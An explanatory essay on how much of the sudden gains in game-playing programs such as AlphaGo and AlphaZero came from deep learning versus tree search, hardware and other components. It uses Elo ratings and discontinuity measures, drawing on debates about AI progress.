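# Deep learning or added components: what caused the sudden gains in game-playing AI

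## Game-playing programs and the parts they are built from

A game-playing program chooses moves in a game such as chess, Go or poker. AI researchers have worked on such programs since the early days of computing, partly because games have fixed rules and clear results, so anyone can check whether a new program beats an old one. Several of the best-known sudden gains in AI came in games. Many of the programs behind them combined older techniques, or code that people wrote for one game, with *deep learning*, which means training neural networks of many layers by adjusting their weights on data or experience. Such a program is a *hybrid system*, and its success alone does not show which part caused the gain.

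The standard case is AlphaGo, a program written at Google DeepMind. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion at the board game Go, in all five formal games of a match. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported this as the first win by a program over a human professional on the full-sized board without a handicap, something people had thought was at least a decade away. AlphaGo used both neural networks and tree search, and the question is which of them made the difference.

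Go programs had used tree search since 2006. Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching that kind of search, wrote in January 2016 that he had expected the whole improvement to come from it. He changed his mind because of one result. A *raw network*, meaning a trained network that picks its moves without searching during play, had won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulated games for every move. This result seems to favor deep learning, although the program that beat Fan Hui was the full one, with its search running on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. Judging what caused the improvement therefore requires knowing what each part does.

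### How a program chooses a move

On its turn, a program lists the legal moves and must choose a good one. One way is to try each move, evaluate the resulting position by scoring how promising it looks, and play the move with the best score. In a traditional chess program, people write the scoring formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the formula in Stockfish, a leading chess program, as a weighted sum of features people chose, such as each side's remaining pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king.

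A formula like this gives inaccurate scores when a capture is about to happen, so the program also looks ahead. *Search* means explicitly trying out possible continuations before choosing a move. The continuations form a tree, with the current position at the root and one branch for every legal move. A program that could follow every branch to the end of the game would need no evaluation formula. It would mark each finished game as won or lost and work backwards to the root, assuming each player makes the best available move.

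No program can check every possible sequence of moves in chess or Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 turns, which gives 35^80, or roughly 10^123, possible sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 turns per game, which gives about 10^360. A machine checking a billion sequences a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27.

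Chess programs get round the problem by stopping the search early and applying the evaluation formula to the positions they have reached. They also use alpha-beta search, which skips branches that are provably worse than one already examined. This approach works poorly in Go, partly because there are far more sequences to search. Looking four turns ahead means about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go programs also lacked a good evaluation formula. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) pointed out that chess methods failed to beat experienced humans even on a small 9×9 board, where Go has fewer legal positions than chess and a similar number of moves per turn. In chess, counting pieces is a good guide to who is ahead. In Go, as Gelly and colleagues (2012) explain in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a player who leads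 in territory often has a worse strategic position, and a stone placed early can decide something hundreds of moves later. The best evaluation formulas for Go were only about as accurate as a beginner's judgment.

Programs could instead evaluate a position with *rollouts*, which are fast simulated games played from that position to the end, often with largely random moves. A single rollout is weak evidence, but the share of wins over many of them is a usable evaluation, and it requires almost no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. However, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rollouts. According to Coulom's *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a precision of 0.01 takes about 10,000 rollouts. Running that many for every legal move wastes computation on obviously bad moves.

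### Policy networks, value networks and self-play

AlphaGo uses two kinds of network to reduce the breadth and depth of its search tree. A *policy network* gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few moves out of 250. A *value network* estimates the expected result from a position, so the search can stop long before the game ends.

DeepMind trained the policy network first, on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move, and it was right for 57% of positions it had never seen. It took 3 milliseconds per position, which is far too slow for rollouts, where the program must choose a move at every turn of thousands of games. For rollouts, the team built a much cruder policy, a linear formula over small patterns of stones, which matched the human move 24% of the time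 but needed only 2 microseconds. This rollout policy also got its weights from human games, but it is not a deep network because it has no stack of layers.

The team next trained a copy of the policy network through *self-play*, in which a program learns from games it plays against itself. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure adjusted its weights to make moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The improved network then played 30 million more games, and the team trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position in each. They used only one position per game because neighbouring positions differ by one stone but share the same final result. When they had trained on every position of complete human games, the network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions.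 After training on the self-play data, one pass of the value network came close to the accuracy of rollouts played with the strong policy network, with 15,000 times less computation.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program of 2017, used no human games. It had one network with two outputs, a list of move probabilities **p** and a value v, and it started from random weights. The program played itself, choosing its moves by tree search, and training reduced this quantity:

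l = (z − v)² − **π** · log **p** + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game (−1, 0 or +1), and **π** gives the probabilities that the search assigned to the moves. The first term pulls v towards z, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last keeps the weights θ from growing large. So the search produces part of the data that the network learns from, whereas in AlphaGo's self-play the network chose its moves without search.

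### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) builds a tree of possible continuations by repeated simulation, favouring moves that have done well so far. In an invented example of AlphaGo's version, the program has three legal moves, A, B and C, and has already run 16 simulations. For each move, it stores the prior probability P from the policy network, the number of visits N, and the average result Q. Q runs from 0 (lost) to 1 (won) in this example, but from −1 to 1 in AlphaGo.

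| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.67 |

The bonus is P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), times a constant that DeepMind set to 5 and that is 1 in this example. It is large for moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits that move more often.

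The first step is *selection*. The simulation follows B, which has the highest sum. It is then the opponent's turn, and the same rule applies from the opponent's side. In this example, the opponent has two replies, D and E. D has a prior of 0.6, three visits and an average of 0.38 for the opponent, so its score is 0.38 + 0.26 = 0.64. E has a prior of 0.4 and no visits; if untried moves start from an average of 0, its score is 0.69. The simulation takes E and reaches a position not yet in the tree.

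In the *expansion* step the program adds this position to the tree, and the policy network processes it once. Its probabilities for the next moves become the stored priors P that will steer later simulations through this spot. (AlphaGo in fact waits until a position has had about 40 visits, because the network is slow.)

In the *evaluation* step, AlphaGo rates the new position with its value network and also plays one rollout from there. Suppose the rating is 0.70 for the program and the program wins the rollout, which counts as 1. AlphaGo gives the two numbers equal weight, so the position gets (0.70 + 1) / 2 = 0.85.

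The last step is *backing up*. The program carries the 0.85 back along the path and updates each move on it. B now has five visits, and its average rises from 0.60 to (4 × 0.60 + 0.85) / 5 = 0.65. A lost rollout would have lowered it to 0.55. A and C keep their old averages, and the next simulation starts from the root with the new numbers. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, since a high average over a few visits may be luck.

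This loop can run on very different parts. Crazy Stone, the 2006 program in which Coulom introduced his version of the method, had no networks. It evaluated positions using only rollouts, with hand-set rules to favour urgent moves such as threats to capture. AlphaZero dropped the rollouts and used its network for every evaluation.

### The programs and their parts

The table lists the main systems by date. In those that play real-time games or games with hidden information, such as poker, search takes a different form or is absent.

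| Date | Program and game | Neural networks | Other parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue (IBM), chess | None | Alpha-beta search on special chips; hand-built evaluation; stored openings and endgames |
| 2006 | Crazy Stone (Coulom), Go | None | MCTS; rollouts; hand-set move rules |
| 2013–2015 | DQN (DeepMind), Atari video games | One network that estimates from the screen the value of each joystick action | A store of past experience for training; no search |
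| 2015–2016 | AlphaGo (DeepMind), Go | Policy network and value network | MCTS; rollouts with a linear policy; some hand-built input features |
| 2017 | AlphaZero (DeepMind), chess, shogi and Go | One network for moves and value | MCTS; the rules of the game |
| 2017 | Libratus (Carnegie Mellon University), poker | None | A strategy computed in advance for a simplified game; search during play; a module that repaired weak spots between sessions |
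| 2018–2019 | OpenAI Five (OpenAI), Dota 2 | One network design, run for each of five heroes and trained by self-play | Scripts for some decisions, such as buying items; no search |
| 2019 | AlphaStar (DeepMind), StarCraft II | A network trained on human games and then against a league of opponents | An interface that supplies game data directly; no search during play |
| 2022 | Cicero (Meta), Diplomacy | A language model for messages; policy and value networks | A planning module; filters on outgoing messages |
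| From 2023 | Language-model agents, many games | A large language model | A *harness*: software that shows the model the game, keeps its notes, supplies tools and carries out its actions |

### How Elo ratings measure strength

To ask how much a part adds, one needs a measure of strength, and for two-player games researchers mostly use the *Elo rating*. In his book *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), Elo, a physicist and chess player, described it as a system in which rating differences convert into scoring probabilities and back. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. In the form now common, player A's expected score against player B is

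E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Take a player rated 200 points above the opponent. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or 0.76. Over 100 games that means 76 points, which could be 76 wins and 24 losses or 52 wins and 48 draws. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

The formula is an approximation. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, checked it against about 2.1 million games between strong human players and nearly 100,000 between chess programs. Among humans, the weaker side did somewhat better than the formula predicts in lopsided pairings, while among programs the stronger side did better than predicted. A large rating gap between two programs may therefore not mean quite the same thing as it would between two people.

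The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. The United States Chess Federation chose 1500 for an average club player, and ChessBase's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* notes that shifting the whole scale would change nothing of substance. DeepMind anchored its scale by giving Fan Hui his published rating of 2,908. Elo put his system in the same class as the Celsius scale, on which 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10.

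Elo ratings predict results only from the difference between two players' ratings, so a component's "share of total strength" has no meaning. If a program rated 3,000 drops to 2,000 when its search is switched off, it loses a third of its rating. Adding 1,000 points to every rating in the pool would change that third to a quarter but leave every predicted result the same. An *ablation*, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system and measures the change, can therefore show a loss of 1,000 Elo points, but the loss can't be converted into a percentage of the program's strength.

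## What a discontinuity is, and whether Go and chess show one

One way to judge a gain in Elo points is to compare it with programs' usual yearly gain. AI Impacts, a research group that works on the future of AI, based its study of sudden gains in technology, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), on this comparison. The group defines a *discontinuity* as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came.

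### Counting in years of past progress

Suppose a record stood at y₀ in year t₀, had been rising by r per year, and reaches y₁ in year t₁. The discontinuity is

D = (y₁ − y₀) / r − (t₁ − t₀)

The first term is the time the gain would have taken at the old rate, and the second is the time it actually took. AI Impacts gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. If a new development takes it to 800 units, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

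The group disregards jumps of less than ten years of progress, counts those of 10 to 100 years as moderate, and counts those of 100 or more as large. It also judges whether the old trend was regular enough for the new point to stand out. Of the 38 trends it examined, from bridge spans to explosives, 20 contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more. The share is high partly because the researchers picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. They leave out cases where a quantity rises from zero because any first step would count as infinitely many years of progress, as AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* explains.

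Whether progress counts as discontinuous depends heavily on the curve fitted to the earlier data. Assuming linear or exponential growth, AI Impacts found eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years in the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876. With a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential, it found none. The SS Great Eastern, a giant civilian steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic one.

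Whether a gain looks like a discontinuity also depends on the metric. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that Elo is a logarithmic scale for a quantity called Bradley–Terry strength. A player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Strength grows tenfold for every 400 Elo points, so a program that gains a steady 50 points a year multiplies its strength by about 1.33 each year. The table compares a hypothetical 500-point jump by such a program with its gain the year before.

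| Metric | Gain in the last ordinary year | Gain in the jump | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| Strength, set to 1 just before the jump | 0.25 | 16.8 | 67 |
| Expected score against a fixed opponent rated 400 points lower before the jump | 0.027 | 0.085 | 3 |

An expected score can't exceed 1, so a program that already wins nearly every game can show almost no jump on that metric. Fitting an exponential curve to strength would give ten years again, because an exponential in strength is a straight line in Elo. Most work on chess and Go fits a straight line to Elo ratings.

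### Chess ratings from 1984 to 2022

Chess has unusually good records. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) rates programs by playing them against one another on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* took the best program's rating at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018 and found no discontinuity of ten years or more. The largest irregularity was a jump in 2008 equal to four years of progress. Elsewhere AI Impacts dates the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, so these figures are rough.

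Rybka, the program that took the lead at that point, used tree search and no deep learning. It was responsible for only part of the jump. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), quoted by AI Impacts, explains that the SSDF introduced Rybka 3 and a faster test computer at the same time. The average program on the list gained 120 points then, which is roughly how much the SSDF's jump exceeded the jumps on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware.

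Deep learning reached the top of these lists in 2020, when Stockfish 12 began to use a small neural network to score positions. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* gives the best rating for each year on two of the lists. On CEGT, the best single-processor rating rose by 125 points in 2020, or 2.7 years of progress at the 2006 to 2019 average of 46 points a year. The best rating on CCRL rose by 38 points, slightly below the average of 40. The two lists calculate Elo with different software, which may explain much of the difference. Both rises are far short of ten years of progress.

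The SSDF's own list shows an even smaller gain at the top. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022), Stockfish 11 has 3,537 points and Stockfish 12 has 3,555, each with a margin of error of 30 to 35 points. By December, after developers had two years to refine their networks, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) put Stockfish 15 at 3,574. Weaker programs gained more. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* (2022) rates the first tested versions of Arasan and Wasp with a neural evaluation 74 and 114 points above their predecessors, although Wasp's lead had shrunk to 89 by May, after more games. Strong chess programs draw many games with one another, which may keep rating gaps at the top small.

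Rating lists also have breaks unrelated to changes in the programs. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the SSDF lowered its whole list by about 70 points in 1989 and by 100 in 2000 to bring it closer to human ratings. Such an adjustment could hide or imitate a small jump between two year-end figures, but it is too small to hide ten years of progress, or about 500 points at the rate of 50 a year given in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*.

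### Go before deep learning

Go players often measure a difference in strength in *stones*, the number of handicap stones the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. One amateur rank corresponds to about one stone. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu, a beginner, up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale, with ranks much closer together in strength. AI Impacts estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year over the three decades before 2013.

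Those decades include the arrival of MCTS in 2006, so the trend already includes one large change of method. MCTS took programs to about 1 dan on the small 9×9 board. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* reports that on the full board, MoGo and Many Faces of Go beat professionals with a handicap of seven stones, and Zen beat the top professional Takemiya Masaki with four in March 2012. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) tracks Zen's rank on KGS, an online Go server, from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012. Four ranks in three years is a little faster than the long-run rate.

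*CGOS max rating graph*, by the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita (2020), plots the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play each other. Monte Carlo programs appear in 2006 and then improve slowly until 2012. Deep learning appears in 2016, with a big jump on the full 19×19 board and little change on the 9×9 board. However, the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so the jump spans several years without data.

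Other records of Go also have weaknesses. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, the programs at one 2014 event ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo ran on more than a thousand processors a year later. The human opponents' ranks also come from national and online systems that differ considerably.

Even with such data, extending the trend gave a reasonable forecast. Brundage's March 2016 essay, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, reports that Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years. Brundage counted the prediction as one year off. The error is two years if superhuman play dates to 2017, as Grace (2020) has it in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Progress slowed after 2011, though, and Brundage thought Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had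 repeated the exercise in 2015. The straight line from 2011 was therefore probably more accurate than one from just before AlphaGo would have been.

### How far ahead of the trend Go was by 2017

A more detailed estimate comes from a 2021 written discussion in which Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, who research AI risk, debated how suddenly AI will improve. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo as a sudden leap. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the leap and calculated its size in stones.

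Go programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and the best programs of 2012 played at 4 or 5 dan. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was 4 to 5 stones stronger, and Christiano attributed one of those stones to its use of more hardware during play. By this measure, AlphaGo was on schedule. But it was an early version that was still improving fast, so he also looked at DeepMind's best system of 2017, which was about eight stones stronger still. (He called it AlphaZero, but the paper he linked describes AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go purely from self-play.) That put Go 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to computing power and estimated that Go was five or six years ahead of schedule.

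Yudkowsky distrusted the unit and asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps, and whether professional ranks are as close together in Elo as they are in stones. The figure of eight extra stones also surprised him, because he would not have been shocked to learn that even a perfect player couldn't give Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, a nine-stone handicap. His underlying worry was that someone had searched afterward for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable.

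Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, which DeepMind put at 230 points, and that his graph of earlier Go progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. He then repeated the calculation in Elo. The earlier rate was about 200 points a year, and the best system of 2017 stood about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012:

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress, and 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead

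He subtracted at least two years from the 11 to account for the hardware used in play, and some more because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences at the top. That left seven to nine years. He later said his best guess, all things considered, was probably ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five.

The table shows how each choice changes the result before any correction for hardware. The last row is a variant of Christiano's calculation that assumes progress of one stone a year and uses DeepMind's figure of 230 points per stone.

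| End point | Earlier rate | Years of progress since 2012 | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1 stone a year | 4–5 | about 4 | 0–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1 stone a year | 12–13 | 5 | 7–8 (Christiano allowed up to 10) |
| AlphaGo Zero | 200 Elo a year | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 230 Elo a year | 14 | 5 | 9 |

The choice of end point matters more here than the choice of unit. Yudkowsky's objection still had some merit, since switching to Elo raised Christiano's own estimate from about five years to about ten. AI Impacts' moderate category begins at ten years, so a correction of a year or two determines whether Go counts as a discontinuity at all.

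### Correcting for hardware, data and effort

Christiano's correction for hardware was rough. Brundage had examined the question in more detail in 2016, shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He argued that one must adjust for hardware, data and effort before treating AlphaGo's strength as evidence of better algorithms.

DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of many sizes. The largest configuration used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program that Brundage could find. The smallest used 48 processors and one graphics chip, and he judged it only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, the best of the older programs. Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 on the smallest configuration to well over 3,000 on the largest, which covers the distance from amateur to professional. A comparison of the large AlphaGo with Crazy Stone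 therefore reflects differences in both method and hardware.

This adjustment mainly handicaps the deep-learning part of AlphaGo. Its networks run on graphics chips, which Crazy Stone didn't use. Leaving only one of these chips limits how many positions the networks can process, but keeps most of the hardware for the rest of the search. The small configuration's modest rating is therefore poor evidence that the networks added little. It does show that the same design would have looked much less impressive on the hardware of earlier years.

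Brundage noted that nobody yet knew how much of AlphaGo's strength depended on the human games it had learned from. He also counted 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo's team, compared with one or two on Facebook's rival program. A project of that size should beat a trend set by small teams even if its ideas are no better.

Brundage also pointed out that DeepMind's comparison left out the newest competitors. Facebook's program, darkfmcts3, combined a neural network with MCTS and reached 5 dan on KGS, two to three ranks higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen briefly ranked at 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly because its developers had added neural networks. Including these programs shrinks AlphaGo's lead over the field but not the apparent contribution of deep learning, because they had adopted it too.

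Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, studied the effect of hardware over the longer history of both games. They collected 31 data points for chess, from 1957 to 2019, and 104 for Go since 1990, and fitted a line of the form

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The slope b was 242 for chess and 246 for Go, so ten times the computing power was associated with about 245 more rating points in either game. The fitted line accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings in chess and 49% in Go. A program's rating was typically 180 points from the line in chess and nearly 400 in Go.

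Methods improved over the same decades as computers did, so a line fitted to computing power alone also captures any better methods that arrived along with faster machines. The 88% and 49% therefore shouldn't be read as hardware's share of the credit. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on experiments by engineers in these fields rather than on the statistics. Those experiments show that a system performs better when it gets more computation, but not how much of the historical gain came from hardware. The paper also cites a study in which a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on an ordinary computer of 1994, which suggests that software contributed a lot. AI Impacts, using what it calls very noisy estimates, finds the chess record consistent with hardware causing about half of the progress.

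Because the fit is looser in Go, changes of method such as MCTS and neural networks may explain more of the gains there. The looser fit may also be due to poorer data. Thompson and colleagues had to infer most Go ratings from the opponent's rank and the number of handicap stones, then convert the ranks into Elo with a European Go Federation formula.

Thompson and colleagues put the average progress in Go at 84 Elo points a year, but Christiano's 3,200 points can't be converted to years at that rate because the two figures use different Elo scales. A rank is worth about 100 points on the European scale and 230 on DeepMind's, so dividing 3,200 by 84 to get a lead of 38 years over the trend would mix units. The 84-point average also includes some deep-learning years, so it doesn't measure the rate of progress before deep learning.

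### Games compared with vision and speech

If deep learning in general caused sudden gains, other fields should also show them when they adopted it. In 2017, Sarah Constantin (srconstantin) compared trends across several fields. She found clear jumps in speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012. For strategy games and most language tasks, she saw no clear sign that deep learning had beaten the earlier trend. Machine translation was ambiguous because different metrics gave different results, and arcade games had no results from before deep learning to compare with.

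Her case on games rested partly on chess, where progress had been roughly linear. Giraffe, the 2015 deep-learning program she cited, was rated only 2,412, about the level of the best programs of the late 1990s. She accepted that AlphaGo was notably stronger than earlier Go programs, but followed Brundage in pointing to its extra hardware and data. She also noted that in DeepMind's tests, exponential growth in hardware had brought at most linear growth in Elo.

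Constantin did not require a jump of any particular size, which weakens the contrast with vision. AI Impacts examined AlexNet, the neural network behind the 2012 jump in image recognition, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years, whether it used the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. It had only two years of earlier contest results from which to estimate the trend. Constantin also corrected her claim that progress in image recognition was slowing down. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, and on a logarithmic scale the error rate fell roughly steadily from 2010 to 2016, apart from the jump.

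She was writing before AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. As Grace recounts, that program won 89 of 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human player, in May. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a gap of about 363 points. At Christiano's earlier rate, that much progress would have taken nearly two years, but it came in five months. The figure may be somewhat too high because the two programs were from the same family.

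AlphaGo Zero also removes one of Brundage's three adjustments. He had written that training entirely by self-play would be more impressive, because the result could not depend on a collection of human games, and AlphaGo Zero was trained that way. The case for adjusting for effort also became weaker. Results collected by computer-go.info show other programs competing with professionals without a handicap in the summer of 2017. DeepZen won one game and lost one at a professional tournament in June, and in July Zen and a program called CGI each won both of their games against a 9-dan professional. A large team may have been necessary to reach this level first, but others followed within two years and could learn from DeepMind's published methods.

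Some people regard AlphaZero, which came at the end of 2017, as a discontinuity in the ability of a single system to play several games. AI Impacts has not investigated that claim, and notes that it matters only if people had already been trying to improve on that metric.

In chess, whether AlphaZero was a sudden jump depends on which programs the trend includes. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, Grace uses a small DeepMind chart to put AlphaZero's rating just below 3,500. Giraffe, an earlier program built on deep learning, was rated 2,412 two years before. The gap of almost 1,100 points is only approximate, because the two ratings come from different pools. At fifty points a year, it would still amount to more than twenty years of progress for deep-learning chess programs. The record for the best chess program of any kind shows no such jump, because programs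 without deep learning were already near AlphaZero's level. Go had no comparable programs before neural networks.

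## What counts as deep learning and what counts as an added component

Giraffe and AlphaZero both count as deep-learning chess programs, but both also use search. Giraffe fed its network's scores into an alpha-beta search, and AlphaZero used Monte Carlo tree search. Someone who credits AlphaZero's strength to deep learning may mean the network, the way DeepMind trained it, or everything that ran during a game, and which parts count as "added" depends on which of these they mean.

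### Three places to draw the line

The narrowest definition of deep learning covers only the trained network. Under that definition, AlphaZero's tree search and the code that implements the game's rules are added components. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, but it had a minute per move and searched about 80,000 positions a second. The winner was therefore a hybrid, and the result doesn't show how the network would have done alone.

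A wider definition of deep learning also includes the training procedure. For AlphaZero, that includes search, because the network learned to match the move probabilities that MCTS produced. Silver and colleagues ran 800 simulations for every move of 44 million training games of chess. The network therefore owes part of its skill to search, even when it plays without it. Under this definition, MCTS is part of deep learning while AlphaZero trains but an added component during a match. AlphaGo's tree search is always an added component, because its networks learned from human games and from self-play without search.

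The broadest definition counts the whole program as deep learning. By that definition, AlphaZero's win over Stockfish is a win for deep learning. This is reasonable if the question is whether programs with deep learning beat programs without it, but it can't show how much the network contributed. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second, almost 900 times as many as AlphaZero, which suggests that AlphaZero's network was very good at picking out the moves worth examining. But the two programs also used different search methods and hardware, so the match doesn't isolate the network's contribution.

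### Kinds of parts outside the network

The non-network parts differ in how much of them could be reused for another game. AlphaZero is a good test of this because DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

| Kind of part | Example | Would it carry over to another game? |
|---|---|---|
| General search | MCTS in AlphaZero | Yes, if the program can generate the positions that follow each move |
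| Simulator of the rules | Code that applies a move and recognises the end of the game | The need for one carries over, but people must write it again |
| Hand-written game knowledge | Stockfish's scoring formula and its stored openings | No |
| Hand-designed training signal | A bonus in training for each captured piece | Usually not |

AlphaZero's search was almost fully general. DeepMind used the same search settings for all three games, except for the amount of random noise that made the program explore, which depended on the typical number of legal moves. Alpha-beta search is general too, but Stockfish's version contains many rules specific to chess, such as one that makes it look further ahead after a check, so its search is partly game knowledge. How search is classified also matters for the wider argument about AI. Gary Marcus counts tree search as a symbolic part that deep learning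 needed, while Richard Sutton groups search with learning as a general method that improves with computing power.

AlphaZero's search relied on an easily overlooked component, a hand-written simulator that used perfect knowledge of the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. When a network plays without search, the program only needs the rules to exclude illegal moves. MuZero, a later DeepMind program, planned with a learned model of the game, so its network did work that hand-written code had done in AlphaZero.

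Some game knowledge is built into the training procedure or the network's design. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change what the position means, so AlphaGo Zero turned each position into eight training examples. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns only move forward, so DeepMind dropped it from AlphaZero. AlphaZero still won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. The result suggests that this knowledge wasn't essential, but DeepMind had also changed how the program replaced its old network during training, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of removing it.

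Even the narrowest definition of deep learning still includes some human knowledge of the game. People decided how to present each board to AlphaZero's network, with extra inputs for castling rights in chess and captured pieces in shogi. The type of network also suits Go especially well, because it applies the same weights at every point of the board and Go's rules are the same at every point.

A training signal can affect how a program plays without being part of the finished program. AlphaZero learned from the final results of games and from its own search, without bonuses for intermediate goals. If DeepMind had added a bonus for capturing pieces, it would have shaped the network's weights but would not have been used during matches. Measuring its effect would have required training a second network without it, because the finished program would have no bonus to switch off. If deep learning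 is defined to include training, the bonus would also count as deep learning, even though a person would have written it for one game.

The trained weights transfer poorly from one game to another. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, which took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the training games. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that one approach could be both general and strong. The training procedure and the search are general, but each network is specialised for one game.

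### Which part was added to which

In computer Go, search mostly came first and deep learning was added to it, so calling search the "added component" can mislead. Programs had used MCTS since 2006, and the Chessprogramming wiki dates the first deep networks that chose Go moves well without search to 2014. Clark and Storkey's eight-layer network beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games. A twelve-layer network by Maddison, Huang, Sutskever and Silver beat it in 97% and matched an MCTS program that simulated a million positions per move. AlphaGo then used its networks within a search design that was almost ten years old.

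The "bolted on" description has some truth to it, however. All four people behind the twelve-layer network later worked on AlphaGo, so in their own work they had a strong network before they added search. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, researchers also added search to policies that could already play without it.

Chess programmers had been putting networks into existing searches for longer. In 1995, NeuroChess combined an alpha-beta search with a network that took 175 hand-made features as input. It won only 13% of its games against GNU Chess. In 2016, DeepChess reached the level of a strong grandmaster with a network that compared two positions and picked the better one. Ordinary alpha-beta search uses a numerical score for each position, so the DeepChess team changed the search to work with the network's comparisons.

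Experts described AlphaGo's parts differently from the start. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions to its win over Fan Hui. Stuart Russell credited deep reinforcement learning combined with value networks that help decide which possibilities to consider. Francesca Rossi pointed to the combination of machine learning and search. Bart Selman called AlphaGo "the first clear hybrid of deep learning with an algorithmic search method." Giraffe had already combined a deep network with alpha-beta search in 2015, so AlphaGo was the first only if Giraffe was not a clear hybrid. Selman's description is still useful because it gives neither part priority.

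Henry Kautz, an AI researcher, proposed a more exact vocabulary in a 2020 lecture. He sorted systems that combine neural networks with *symbolic* methods, which work on explicit symbols by explicit rules, into five types:

- *symbolic Neuro symbolic*: a network turns symbols into other symbols, and all the processing in between is neural.
- *Symbolic[Neuro]*: a symbolic problem solver calls a network as a subroutine.
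- *Neuro ∪ compile(Symbolic)*: training puts symbolic knowledge into a network's weights.
- *Neuro → Symbolic*: a network turns raw input, such as an image, into symbols for a separate reasoning program.
- *Neuro[Symbolic]*: a network contains a symbolic reasoner and calls on it.

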